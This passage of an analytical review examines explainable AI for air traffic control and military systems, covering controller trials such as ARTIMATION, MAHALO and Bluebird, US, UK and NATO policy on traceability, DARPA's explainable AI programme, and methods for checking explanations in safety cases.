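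ARTIMATION's participants wanted displays that leave the radar picture visible, and most would have preferred to open the tool only when needed. Some wanted to know more about how the algorithm chose its solutions. The experts noticed that it tended to move as few aircraft as possible, whereas they would often make small changes to several aircraft so that no single flight bore the whole burden. A controller who knew only that the proposed routes were conflict-free would not know that the algorithm's goal differed from their own. The system's goal is the first item on EASA's list of useful content.

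Controllers seem to agree more on principles than on solutions. Hurter and colleagues cite a 2001 study across seven countries that found general agreement on the rules and principles for resolving conflicts, including eleven things a controller should never do. In MAHALO, most controllers varied which aircraft they turned, in which direction and by how much, even when the same conflict was repeated. An explanation based on a shared principle, such as moving as few aircraft as possible, may therefore suit more people than one that tries to match a typical solution.

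CORDIS's *Finding automation's place within air traffic control systems* reports that controllers in MAHALO were open to the tool but less keen to base decisions on its output without inspecting it first.

### Whether explanations improved understanding

ARTIMATION's extra displays did not improve participants' self-rated understanding. Experts rated their understanding of how the advice was generated at 4.0 out of 5 with the plain display, 3.5 with the heat map and 3.2 with the storyboard. The students' ratings were 4.4, 4.1 and 3.7. The differences between displays were not statistically significant for the experts alone, but all participants together rated their understanding significantly higher with the plain display than with the storyboard.

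The difficulty of the conflict affected participants' ratings more than the display did. On easy conflicts, they rated their understanding of why the tool had proposed a solution at about 4.3 with all three displays. On hard conflicts, where explanations should be most useful, the rating fell to 3.4, and again the display made no difference. However, these averages appear to come from only nine people, because nearly all the averages in the same tables are whole multiples of one ninth, which ratings from 21 people could not have produced.

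Participants rated their own understanding, and such ratings can be wrong. A person may feel they understand a simple picture because they have no questions about it. Showing participants a new conflict and asking what the algorithm will propose would be more informative. Hurter and colleagues distinguish between describing a system to users and enabling them to predict its behaviour, and they were attempting only to describe it.

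The heat map could also mislead controllers. It adds up the routes that the algorithm explored, and a genetic algorithm concentrates its search around solutions that have already scored well. A controller might assume that an area without green is unsafe when the algorithm has barely searched it.

MAHALO had little room to show an improvement, because in Sweden the middle half of the ratings for personalised advice already ran from 5 to 6 on a six-point scale with only the heading line. A controller with 20 years of experience may not need much explanation of two aircraft on converging paths and a line showing a turn.

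Bluebird offers better evidence that an explanation can give controllers specific information. When Hawk highlighted an aircraft called TomJet as a risk, the controllers saw that the reason was that a faster aircraft might catch up with a slower one. They dismissed the 12-knot difference in speed as "basically nothing". At that rate, the faster aircraft would take 25 minutes to gain 5 miles. The controllers had found an overly cautious rule that an engineer could correct.

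Even with the display, the controllers could not work out why Hawk kept giving headings to another aircraft that could have returned to its own route. They liked seeing Falcon's full plans but found them "a lot to interpret". Because Falcon optimises many aircraft together, it may turn one for a reason that involves another several aircraft away. Procter and colleagues report no sessions without the highlights, so their results do not show whether experienced controllers could have found the same faults just by watching the traffic.

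### Acceptance and trust

Westin and colleagues found that the level of explanation given with advice to controllers had no significant overall effect on any of their seven measures. They had expected controllers to respond better to advice with more explanation, but the data slightly favoured less explanation. With 18 controllers in one analysis and 14 in the other, a simple comparison of two displays would reliably detect only a large difference, of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 standard deviations, so the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm.

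The researchers think the diagram and text made disagreement easier to see because they showed how far apart the aircraft would pass, so controllers could compare that distance with the one they preferred. In one Italian scenario, the optimised advice was designed to keep the aircraft 7.7 miles apart. Among controllers given the full explanation, the median change to that distance was zero for those who usually left about that much space and 2.57 miles for those with different preferences.

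This account is plausible but rests on weak evidence. The same difference between the two groups appeared without the text, though it was not significant. The researchers also divided the controllers into groups after noticing a pattern in their earlier solutions. They compared the groups on seven measures, in four scenarios and at three levels of explanation, which makes 84 comparisons. Eleven were significant, when about four would be expected by chance.

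*Transparent and Personalised AI Support in Air Traffic Control*, an account of MAHALO's first results, describes when an explanation ought to matter most: "It's doing a strange thing, but I understand why". MAHALO's text gave the distance the advice aimed for but didn't show that the advice was better than the controller's own choice. Westin and colleagues recommend that future systems compare the two, as the message about Westport and Eastham does.

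The kind of advice had a clearer effect than the explanation, though not always in the expected direction. Controllers agreed most with the optimised advice in one Italian scenario, but more with the personalised and group advice in one Swedish scenario. The personalised advice was less personal than planned. There was too little data to train a reliable model for each controller, so the researchers built individual profiles from patterns in earlier solutions instead. An earlier project, MUFASA, had avoided this problem by replaying 16 controllers' own past solutions to them in disguise. The controllers accepted these more often, and responded to them faster, than advice that did not match their own solutions.

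In ARTIMATION, experts accepted the plain display significantly more than the two with extra explanation. All 11 preferred it in the interviews, mainly because it was quick to read. They may also have preferred it partly because it resembled tools they already knew. Students accepted all three displays more readily than the experts did, with no significant difference between the displays.

The brain recordings suggested a different ranking. Hurter and colleagues compared activity in the right and left frontal areas to produce an index, which they take as a sign of instinctive acceptance. The index was highest for the storyboard among experts and for the heat map among students. None of these differences in the index was statistically significant, so they are a poor reason to discount what the experts said.

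TAPAS, a European project that tried explanations for conflict resolution and traffic flow planning, reported a warmer reaction than some other projects did. According to CORDIS, it observed "impressive user acceptance" in week-long trials with controllers. The project based that judgement on observation and feedback, which cannot separate the effect of the explanations from the effects of the tool itself or the researchers' presence.

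Higher acceptance is a doubtful goal, and EASA acknowledges that an explanation which reveals a malfunction will not raise trust. Bluebird's controllers became more negative each time an agent failed to plan early for a pair of aircraft. Procter and colleagues found that controllers could understand an agent's behaviour and still not trust it, even when it was safe, if it fell short of their professional standards. Bernard and colleagues' aim of appropriate use, mentioned in the first section, fits these results better than acceptance does.

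### Workload and time

MAHALO's explanations had no significant effect on workload or on the time controllers took to respond. The only overall effect on workload was in one of the four scenarios, where workload rose as the advice moved further from the controller's own preferences.

The simulation was less demanding than a real shift. Controllers sent instructions by data link and had no radio calls to answer, the agent did the routine work, and the simulator paused after each response so that controllers could fill in their ratings. Reading an extra diagram takes little effort under those conditions, but it could be harder in a busy sector, where a controller reads it while someone is calling.

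ARTIMATION's participants thought the two richer displays would take longer to check, and that a controller absorbed in one might lose track of the rest of the sector. They saw little use for advice on conflicts between two aircraft, which they can easily solve themselves, and more use for it in conflicts involving three or more. So they would be most willing to accept the tool's help when they were busiest and had the least time to read its explanations.

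Many therefore thought the richer displays were better suited to planning, training and debriefing, and the plain display to live traffic. EASA's latent explainability follows the same logic. Two controllers warned that trainees who use such a tool too early might copy its strategy before developing their own.

### Decision quality and over-reliance

Neither European project gives good evidence that explanations led to better decisions. MAHALO measured how far controllers changed the proposed distance between aircraft, which shows disagreement with the advice rather than error. In one Swedish scenario, the optimised advice aimed for 10.5 miles, and one group of controllers cut this by a median of 3.24 miles, to about 7. This is still well above the 5-mile minimum, and it shortens the detour but reduces the margin. Whether the change improved the plan depends on how much the extra margin is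 worth.

Hurter and colleagues found that people who were more willing to accept the tool also gave it higher scores for "human performance". That measure combined questionnaire ratings of usability, trust, situation awareness and expected benefits at work, so the correlation mostly means that people who liked the tool also thought it would help them.

More seriously, the interviews showed that students in particular began to doubt their own solutions when the tool proposed something different. Experts compared the proposal with their own plan, which they assumed at first was better. Participants also warned that controllers who came to trust such a tool might stop checking it, and could lose vigilance and skill over the years. These are predictions from a session of about two hours, but the interviews suggest that the least experienced users are most at risk.

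MAHALO could not test this danger, because all three kinds of advice were meant to solve the conflict. Natural errors would be too rare to study in a trial of this size. The 32 controllers completed 576 runs in total, so a tool that gave dangerous advice once in a thousand conflicts would probably not have done so during the experiment.

To measure over-reliance, researchers would have to plant wrong advice, showing some of it with an explanation and some without. A useful explanation should make controllers less likely to accept the wrong advice without making them reject more of the right advice. However, controllers who know they are in an experiment may check more carefully than they would after six months of good advice. Repeating the test with controllers who have used the tool for six months would give a better estimate.

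## What armed forces require, and tests on military tasks

Armed forces write their own requirements for AI and approve their own systems. EASA and the FAA do not approve weapons, and most military aircraft fall outside their rules. Military operators also face an enemy who will try to deceive their AI systems, which the air traffic trials did not include.

### What the official texts ask for

The most detailed text is the US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually known as Directive 3000.09. It covers autonomous weapons, which can select and engage targets without further input from an operator, and semi-autonomous weapons, which should engage only targets that an operator has selected. It also applies the department's five ethical principles for AI, adopted in February 2020, including that AI should be "traceable". NATO set out similar principles in its 2021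 AI strategy. The UK Ministry of Defence also did so, in a policy it now enforces through JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024).

| Text | What it asks for | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Technologies and data sources that relevant staff can audit and explain | The US Defense Department, with waivers for urgent need |
| US "traceable" principle | Staff with an appropriate understanding of the technology, and methods, data sources and documents that others can audit | The US Defense Department, including its weapons through the directive |
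| NATO's principle of explainability and traceability | AI that is appropriately understandable and transparent, with review and validation by NATO or its members | Nobody in law; it is a political commitment |
| JSP 936 | Systems and outputs that the relevant people appropriately understand, with the means to do so built into the design | The UK Ministry of Defence, as internal policy |

The American directive requires technologies to be "explainable by relevant personnel", so the department's own staff must be able to explain them. The operator's display must be easy to understand, report the system's status and show which actions are the operator's and which are the system's. The directive does not require a weapon to give its operator a reason for choosing a target. A developer could meet the directive's requirements with good documents, training and a clear screen, without using LIME,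 SHAP or any similar method. The British wording is stronger because it covers outputs as well as systems, but the word "appropriately" lets the ministry decide how much understanding is enough.

Directive 3000.09 also leaves out systems that are not weapons. A target recogniser built into a missile is covered, but separate software that recommends targets to a headquarters may not be. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, argues that the Pentagon should treat the whole chain from finding a target to striking it as a weapon system. That would bring many decision aids under the directive.

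Three senior officials must approve most new autonomous weapons before formal development, and three must approve them again before they enter service. In the second review, officials check, among other things, that engineers can reprogram the system quickly enough to correct unintended behaviour. Explanation methods could help, because engineers must find the cause of a fault before they can correct it. Some weapons are exempt, such as supervised systems that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles.

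### Military airworthiness

Military aircraft also have to be safe to fly. The Chicago Convention, the treaty governing international civil aviation, does not cover them, so each country has its own military airworthiness authority. European countries have agreed common requirements, known as EMARs, but these bind a country's forces only after that country adopts them. None of these arrangements includes a military equivalent of EASA's nineteen explainability objectives.

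Directive 3000.09 requires safety work under a US military standard, MIL-STD-882E. The standard grades software by how severe an accident could be and how much control the software has. At the highest grade, developers must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. Analysing the code reveals little about a neural network, for the same reason that DO-178C works poorly on one.

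In *Towards a Regulatory Framework for the Certification of AI/ML-based Airborne Systems*, Capdevila Llompart (2023) found that military efforts to adapt certification to AI lagged behind civil ones. The thesis applies EASA's guidance to a camera system for air-to-air refuelling, in which a neural network helps guide a tanker's boom to the receiving aircraft. It also proposes a NATO standard for AI in military aircraft.

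Refuelling suits the civil approach fairly well because both crews cooperate and engineers can list most of the conditions they will meet. Target identification is harder because an enemy can learn the limits of the ODD and deliberately operate outside them. If engineers define the ODD by weather, range and vehicle type, for example, an enemy might cover a vehicle with material that never appeared in the training images.

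### Why the EU AI Act does not apply

Article 2(3) of the EU AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether by an army or a private company. The main reasons given in the Act's preamble are that national security remains the responsibility of the member states and that international law is a more suitable framework for regulating AI in the use of lethal force.

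The word "exclusively" limits the exclusion, so if a company sells the same engine-monitoring tool to an air force and an airline, the Act still applies to the civil version, though in aviation it applies only indirectly, through the Commission's rules. A targeting system with no civil use is outside the Act, but its developer may still have to satisfy national military policy and the law of war.

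### What changed in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (5 June 2026) ordered the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 by 3 September and to review it every year. It also rescinded National Security Memorandum 25, the previous administration's policy on AI in national security, along with its associated guidance. The requirements described above come from the directive's 2023 text, so a developer would need to check them against any later version.

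Under the memorandum, AI should be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". It defines controllability as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and take corrective action. A drone is controllable in this sense if a commander can see it turn the wrong way and recall it, even without knowing why it turned. The memorandum never mentions explainability or traceability. It does not repeal the "traceable" principle, but agencies have to bring their policies into line with the memorandum.

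A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, to ask how the Pentagon would reduce the risks of a revision that shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force (Gallego, 2026). Michael Horowitz, who was responsible for the 2023 update, was less worried. He told NOTUS (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*) that he trusted the military to put reliability first in the weapons it fields, and that Congress could pass a law to secure the human role.

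Public statements about that role do not always match the policy. A Pentagon official told NOTUS that, under the directive, a human operator had always been "in the loop". But the directive's definition of an autonomous weapon covers one that, once activated, selects and engages targets with no further human input. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* pointed out that the version before 2023 did not require a human in the loop either. The difference affects what people need explained, because an operator who approves each target can ask for a reason each time, while one who only switches the weapon on needs to know beforehand how it will behave.

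In October 2026, the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported on Pentagon AI projects that included target-recognition weapons. According to Eisner (2026), in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*, officials acknowledged that projects did not always closely follow the department's AI guidelines.

### Judging a model by the standards for intelligence analysts

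Sutthithatip and colleagues used a US Intelligence Community Directive to work out what explainable AI would need to do to earn trust. Their abstract does not give the directive's number, but it is almost certainly ICD 203, *Analytic Standards*, which sets nine standards for human analysts. For example, analysts must describe the quality of their sources, explain their uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions, consider alternatives and say why a judgement has changed.

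To see what three of these standards would mean for a model, suppose an aid that labels vehicles in drone images reports "missile launcher, 0.82".

**Sources.** The report should identify the sensor that took the image, when it was taken, and any other evidence that supports the label. A knowledge graph could record this, but LIME and SHAP could not. NOTUS reports that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school in Iran that they had labelled as a military facility, reportedly because of outdated data. An explanation that gave "listed as a military facility" as the reason could have been faithful, but only the date of the listing would have shown that the information was old.

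**Uncertainty.** ICD 203 ties words to probabilities, so that "likely" means 55–80% and "very likely" 80–95%. A score of 0.82 would therefore become "very likely a missile launcher". That could be badly wrong even for a network that was well calibrated in testing. Suppose half the test vehicles were launchers, but only one in 50 is a launcher where the drone is flying. If the images are otherwise similar, the probability becomes

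$$\frac{0.82 \times \frac{0.02}{0.5}}{0.82 \times \frac{0.02}{0.5} + 0.18 \times \frac{0.98}{0.5}} \approx 0.09$$

On the ICD 203 scale, 9% is "very unlikely". ICD 203 also separates the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, which depends on the quality of the evidence. A network usually gives one number, so the developer would have to add a separate warning that, for instance, the training data contained few images of deserts.

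The aid could show alternatives by listing its next-best label, such as "fuel tanker, 0.12". But it can only list categories that its developers chose, so if they never included buses, it cannot suggest that the vehicle is a bus. A counterfactual does not solve this, because it shows how changing the image would change the label, while an analyst considering alternatives asks what else could have produced the same image.

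US government researchers turned the nine standards into a checklist for AI, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table. Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) tested it in *Evaluating Trustworthiness of AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems* with 177 subject-matter experts. Some used an aid for checking identities and others used one for summarising text. Each aid had two versions, one designed to score high on the checklist and one designed to score low. Experts who rated their aid higher on the checklist also trusted it more, but the researchers warned that higher ratings might not lead to better joint performance by the person and the aid.

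### DARPA's explainable AI programme

DARPA announced its explainable AI programme in 2016, and the research ran from 2017 to 2021. The programme aimed to produce models that people could understand, appropriately trust and manage, while keeping their accuracy high. Eleven teams built explainable systems, some to help analysts sort through data and others to explain autonomous machines. A separate group studied the psychology of explanation.

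DARPA wanted the teams to test their explanations on people. In a typical study, one group used an AI system with explanations and another used the same system without them. Researchers measured participants' satisfaction, task performance and trust, and how well they could predict the system's behaviour. *DARPA's Explainable AI (XAI) Program* (Gunning, Vorm and colleagues, 2021) reports about 12,700 participants in all. Roughly 10,800 took part without supervision, for example through an online marketplace for small jobs, so the results mostly describe members of the public.

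COGLE, led by the research company PARC, dealt with drones that deliver supplies to military units in mountains. For each mission, participants decided which of two AI-controlled drones would do better. Flying low over a ridge might make the delivery more accurate but increase the risk of a crash, so the better choice depended on the terrain and the mission's goals. COGLE gave three kinds of explanation: text describing what each drone did, text giving reasons based on the drone's strengths and weaknesses, and maps marking where the risks were. The team found those strengths and weaknesses by changing missions and observing how each drone's performance changed.

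In *Explaining Autonomous Drones*, Stefik, Youngblood and colleagues (2021) tested whether showing participants explanations after they made a choice taught them to choose better on later missions. They report only a small effect. There were too many combinations of terrain, route and goal for people to learn a general rule from a few cases. The team concluded that explanations would probably help more before a decision, when the user could apply them to the mission at hand. This conclusion is reasonable, but the team reached it after seeing the results, so it still needs to be tested in a separate experiment.

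According to the programme's retrospective, users preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions. It also found that explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need help, and that the effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. Explanations were most useful when the AI was wrong or the case was unusual. That is encouraging for military use, where operators most need to catch errors, but operators doing hard tasks under fire also have the least attention to spare for reading explanations.

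### Explaining agents that learn air combat

One promising method for air-combat agents is *reward decomposition*. Developers normally train an agent on a single reward that mixes several aims. With this method they keep the aims separate, and the agent learns a Q-value, or expected future reward, for each one. The agent still chooses the action *a* with the highest total in situation *s*:

$$Q(s,a) = \sum_c Q_c(s,a)$$

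where *c* stands for each aim. Here is an invented choice between two manoeuvres:

| Aim | Turn towards the opponent | Break away |
|---|---|---|
| Gain a firing position | 6 | 2 |
| Avoid the opponent's fire | −3 | −1 |
| Stay above minimum height | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 2 | 1 |

The agent turns towards the opponent because doing so raises its predicted reward for firing position by 4, which outweighs the combined loss of 3 in predicted reward for danger and height. Unlike a SHAP value, this explanation needs no baseline, and the numbers in the table directly determine the action. They do not show why the network predicts such a high reward for the firing position.

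Saldiran and colleagues used reward decomposition to explain a simulated air-combat agent's behaviour across many tactical situations rather than at a single moment. The explanations showed which aims dominated in different positions and revealed strengths and weaknesses in the agent's tactics. A developer could use them to find, for example, positions where the agent pursues a shot and neglects its own defence. The findings concern the agent and do not establish that a pilot would understand it better.

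Another DARPA-funded team had already tested this kind of explanation on people. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019), Anderson, Dodge and colleagues had 124 non-experts watch an agent play a simple strategy game. One group saw bars showing the expected reward for each aim, one saw saliency maps, one saw both and one saw neither. Only the group with both described the agent's behaviour significantly better than the group with neither. A fighter pilot would start with far more knowledge but have much less time to look at two displays.

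More recent work covers teams of aircraft. In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) adapted several explanation methods to simulated battles. They argue that the results could help with planning and with training military staff. When several aircraft are involved, an explanation of one manoeuvre may be longer because it has to refer to what another aircraft is about to do. Like the wins of the fuzzy air-combat program ALPHA, this work shows what is possible in simulation but does not measure any benefit to pilots.

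Flight trials have concentrated on performance and safety. DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme put learned agents in control of the X-62A, a modified F-16, and made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023. Engineers changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software in that time. Safety pilots could take over at any point, but DARPA said they did not need to during the dogfights against a crewed F-16. In May and June 2025, Saab and the German company Helsing flew an agent called Centaur on three flights in a Gripen E fighter. It manoeuvred the aircraft in long-range combat and cued the pilot to fire. A firing cue is a good test case for explanations because the pilot has to accept or reject it within seconds, but the published accounts of the flights describe what the agent did.

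### Do commanders need explanations?

Supporters of explanation base their case on responsibility. The Pentagon official who spoke to NOTUS said that responsibility for the lawful use of an AI tool rests with the operator and the chain of command, not with the software. The law of war requires those who plan an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. A commander who sees only "missile launcher, 0.82" has little to verify. With the image, its date and the main alternative identification, the commander can send another drone or ask an analyst. In *The Governance Of AI-Driven Systems For The Military*, Zampaglione, Fukai Sanchez and Castro (2026) ask how armed forces can preserve ethical judgement and legal accountability. They consider three possible answers: human control, limits on system design, and oversight throughout a system's life. Explanations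 could support human control, but the other two do not depend on them.

Sceptics reply that there is often no time. In *'It's not science fiction'*, Barrett (2026) reports an argument from Michael Hiatt, chief technology officer of the counter-drone weapons maker Epirus. He says that when drones arrive in large numbers and the crew has seconds to react, they need to trust the system already. Hiatt's company benefits from that trust, but the time limit is real. Even planned strikes can come quickly. NOTUS reported that Anthropic's model Claude helped to orchestrate 1,000 attacks in the first 24 hours of a US operation against Iran. That is an average of one every 86 seconds, although many people can review targets in parallel.

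Explanations may also persuade people to accept AI advice they should reject. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2021), Bansal, Wu and colleagues gave people AI advice on judging the tone of reviews and answering law-school test questions. Participants were more likely to accept the advice when it came with an explanation, whether it was right or wrong, and their answers were no more accurate than with the advice alone. These were civilians with nothing at stake, so the effect could be larger or smaller for officers choosing targets, though there is no obvious reason for time pressure to reduce it.

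An accident in March 2003 illustrates both positions. A US Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's computer had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, using criteria that were too broad for the threat from Iraq. It also found that the Patriot crew's training had concentrated on recognising generic threats and spent too little time on spotting false alarms. An explanation such as "its flight path matches an anti-radiation missile" would have been faithful and might have made the crew more certain. Better criteria and training address the problem directly. But a message that a returning friendly aircraft could produce the same flight path would have given the crew a reason to hesitate.

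Training also has limits. Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice, those with a little knowledge tended to rely on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew more. A short introductory course might therefore do harm. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, puts more weight on simulations and exercises to build trust between pilots and uncrewed aircraft. These would need to include failures, because pilots who only see the AI succeed learn only to accept its advice. Tucker (2026), in *Will airmen trust AI?*, adds that operators will need new doctrine and permissions as well as training.

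The two sides are partly talking about different decisions. A planner choosing a target for tomorrow has time to examine sources and alternatives, and little excuse for not doing so. A crew defending a ship against a missile has no such time, so its commander has to exercise judgement earlier, by deciding where, when and against what to switch the system on. The commander needs a global explanation of the system's limits to make that decision, backed by test results. Department of Defense policy already tends towards this approach, since it requires autonomous weapons to complete an attack within the time and area that the commander intends, or else stop or ask the operator. The hard cases are those in between, where an officer has a minute or two per target. An explanation short enough to read in that time might be too short to expose an error, and the civilian evidence gives good reason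 to test for this before relying on such explanations.

### Secrecy

Outsiders can rarely check any of this, because the training data may reveal what a country's sensors can see and test results may reveal when a weapon fails. Even a single explanation can be sensitive. If it shows that a launcher would have been labelled differently with its wheels covered, an engineer can use it to find a weakness in the system, but an enemy could use it to hide a launcher. A force may therefore have to limit who sees detailed explanations, including among its own operators and allies.

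Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to make its reviews of autonomous weapons transparent and to limit waivers, and noted that Directive 3000.09 does not apply to the CIA. Congress has since acted on part of this by enacting a provision on notification of waivers under the directive (AGORA, *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*). The Senate's bill for the following year would also require the Pentagon to report incidents involving autonomous weapons and share details of its AI safety testing with Congress, according to NOTUS. *Britain's military AI revolution* (Overton, 2026), written for the campaign group Action on Armed Violence, raises similar concerns about secrecy and weak safeguards.

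Because there is little outside checking, more depends on independent testers inside the government. Directive 3000.09 gives a central role to the Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who sets standards for realistic tests and judges whether major weapons meet them. In May 2025, Hegseth ordered that office cut to 46 staff, about half its previous size. The 2026 memorandum calls for standard test methods for national security AI, but allows agencies to publish them only "where appropriate" and adds a classified annex. Academic researchers mostly must use public simulators and volunteers, so they can show that an explanation method misleads people in general, but not whether it misleads the crew of a particular weapon.

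## Using explanations as evidence in a safety case

A safety case has three parts. A *claim* is a statement that could be true or false, such as "the conflict alert is safe enough for use in this sector". The *argument* breaks the claim into smaller claims and gives the reasons why these together establish it. The *evidence*, such as a test report, supports the smallest claims directly.

For the conflict alert, the argument might be that the tool rarely misses a conflict within its ODD, and that a separate 5-mile alarm catches the conflicts it misses. Tests on recorded traffic would support the first claim, and tests of the alarm would support the second. Reviewers look for *defeaters*, which are reasons to doubt a claim or its evidence. For example, the recorded traffic might contain hardly any passes at 4.6 miles, where the hypothetical investigator found a dip in the network's scores.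 An explanation could support a claim about how the network works, or help to answer a defeater like this one.

### A published case for an air traffic agent

*Explainable Reinforcement Learning Agent for Air Traffic Control*, a case study in assurance, outlines an argument of this kind for an agent from Project Bluebird, the British partnership behind Hawk and Falcon. The agent, a small neural network with two hidden layers of 64 units each, recommends turns, climbs and descents. Its training rewarded it for keeping aircraft apart and near their planned routes, and for avoiding excessive or oscillating instructions.

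The case study describes a hypothetical trial on live traffic in one London sector. A controller accepts, changes or overrides each recommendation and gives all the instructions to pilots. Nobody has yet collected the evidence the case study requires.

The top claim is that the agent's behaviour during the trial is explainable enough for controllers to supervise it, engineers to oversee its development and authorities to evaluate it. The case study suggests four lines of argument. Here each one is restated as a claim that evidence could confirm or refute:

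| Line of argument | Sub-claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The agent has learned to put separation ahead of a direct route | Comparisons of agents trained with different weights on each part of the reward |
| Controllers' workload | Explanations help controllers judge the advice without distracting them from the traffic | Workload measurements, and response times in simulator trials with and without explanations |
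| Monitoring | The agent stays within the conditions where engineers have shown it to be competent, or the system warns the controller | Tests at the edges of those conditions, comparisons with rule-based agents, and detectors for unfamiliar traffic |
| Governance | People will notice problems, investigate them and act | Design and training records, logs of controllers' overrides, and agreed rules for stopping the trial |

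The top claim is about explainability, so it could be true even of an agent that puts aircraft too close together. A safety case would need further claims about performance. The arguments about monitoring and governance could also succeed even if the explanations of individual recommendations were poor.

None of the four includes a claim that the explanations match the network, although the controllers' line in particular depends on it. In the case study's example of an explanation, the agent turned aircraft A left because aircraft B was closing from the right, and would not have turned it if B had been 5 nautical miles further away. Engineers can test the second part by moving B in the simulator and running the network again. The stated reason for the turn is harder to test because moving B also changes its distance from every other aircraft in the sector, so the turn might disappear for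 a different reason.

A separate network estimates how much future reward the agent can expect, and engineers could show this estimate to the controller during the trial as a sign of confidence. A falling estimate might mean that two aircraft are getting too close, or only that one faces a long detour. Engineers would have to compare the estimates with what happened in real traffic before a controller could rely on them.

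The reward itself may be wrong. If its designers gave too little weight to a rare but dangerous situation, the agent would handle that situation badly every time. A faithful explanation would show that the agent was pursuing its reward, which would not help an engineer who didn't already suspect that the reward was wrong.

### Checking an explanation against the model

For a surrogate model, the simplest check is to count how often it gives the same output as the original. Over *n* situations, the agreement between the surrogate *g* and the model *f* is

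$$F = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\,[\,g(x_i) = f(x_i)\,]$$

where the bracket counts 1 for a match and 0 for a mismatch. Suppose a surrogate for the conflict alert agrees with the network in 98% of 10,000 simulated situations. That leaves 200 disagreements. They probably cluster near the boundary between alert and no alert, because both models will usually get the obvious cases right. If 400 of the situations lie near the boundary and contain all 200 disagreements, the surrogate is wrong half the time in the region where a controller most needs it.

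EASA warns that abrupt changes in a model's output can make it hard to build a proper surrogate, and an alert threshold creates such a change. A surrogate that never gave an alert would still agree with the network 98% of the time if the network gave only 200 alerts in 10,000 situations. An applicant should therefore report agreement separately for alerts, for non-alerts and for situations near the boundary. The applicant also needs to test many situations near the boundary, because even with no disagreements in 300 independent situations, the true disagreement rate could be as high as 1% at 95% confidence.

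Luettig, Akhiat and Daw (2024) similarly argue in *ML meets aerospace* that if a model meets a requirement to recognise an object 98% of the time, its developers still have to show that its failures in the other 2% of cases don't make the aircraft unsafe.

Engineers can also change the inputs that an explanation ranks as important and check whether the model's performance drops. In *permutation importance*, which the air traffic case study recommends, they shuffle one input's values among the test cases. On the five conflict-alert cases, shuffling the miss distances lowers the proportion of correct decisions from 100% to 72% on average, and shuffling the times lowers it to 80%. A global explanation that ranked time above distance would fail this check. The result depends on the test cases. If every encounter had 3 minutes to go, shuffling the times would change nothing. Like the other methods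 that change one input at a time, shuffling can also create impossible situations.

A third check is stability. If the miss distance changes from 4.0 to 4.1 miles and the score barely changes, the explanation should barely change either. Stability alone proves little, because an explanation that never changes would also pass this check, whereas a faithful one has to change when the model's output jumps. Luettig and colleagues warn that rankings of important inputs can vary considerably with the complexity of the model, which makes them an unstable basis for certification.

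Finally, engineers can replace the network's trained parameters with random ones and see whether the explanation changes. Some saliency maps fail this test, as described earlier. LIME and SHAP should normally pass, because they work from the network's outputs, which will change.

The same idea could work for written explanations. In the fault-diagnosis system that uses a language model to write maintenance reports, engineers could replace the neural network's chosen faults with random ones. If mechanics found the reports just as convincing, a convincing report would be no evidence that the network had chosen well.

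### No agreed test for a valid explanation

These checks produce numbers, but an authority still has to decide which are good enough. Objective EXP-17 in Issue 2 of EASA's concept paper requires valid explanations without defining "validity" or stating a means of compliance. An explanation based on an out-of-date radar position could match the network's calculation exactly and still mislead the controller about the traffic.

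EASA's summary of NPA 2025-07 and its announcement of proposed Issue 3 do not mention a test for valid explanations either, although summaries this short could easily omit one. In a paper for Asia-Pacific authorities in September 2026, EASA wrote that the level of explanation should be "fit for the safety and operational context", but did not say how to measure this.

Neither the NPA nor Issue 3 is final. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reported in September that comments on the NPA had closed in March and that EASA had not yet responded. For now, an applicant should expect to propose its own checks and thresholds and agree them with EASA.

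### ADIMA, a system that identifies lights

Luettig and colleagues applied both EASA's guidance and the Overarching Properties to ADIMA, a small system that identifies which device is wired to an aircraft computer from how the device's voltage changes with current. In the demonstration, the devices are LEDs of four colours, used for cabin lighting at level D or emergency lighting at level A. Mistaking another device for an LED could start a fire, which the team classed as catastrophic.

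One neural network, the classifier, identifies the colour. Another, an *autoencoder*, compresses the measured curve and then reconstructs it. A large reconstruction error means the curve is unlike those in the training data, so ADIMA can reject the device before using the classifier's answer.

The classifier made no mistakes on its training and validation data. But when the team connected motors or left sockets empty, it classified each motor and empty socket as an LED, usually with 100% confidence. The autoencoder's typical error was about 0.00006 for a healthy LED, 0.1 for an unknown device and 10 for an empty socket, which makes unknown devices and empty sockets easy to reject. However, it missed an unfamiliar type of green LED that behaved like a blue one. The team found these weaknesses by testing on unusual devices, without needing LIME or SHAP.

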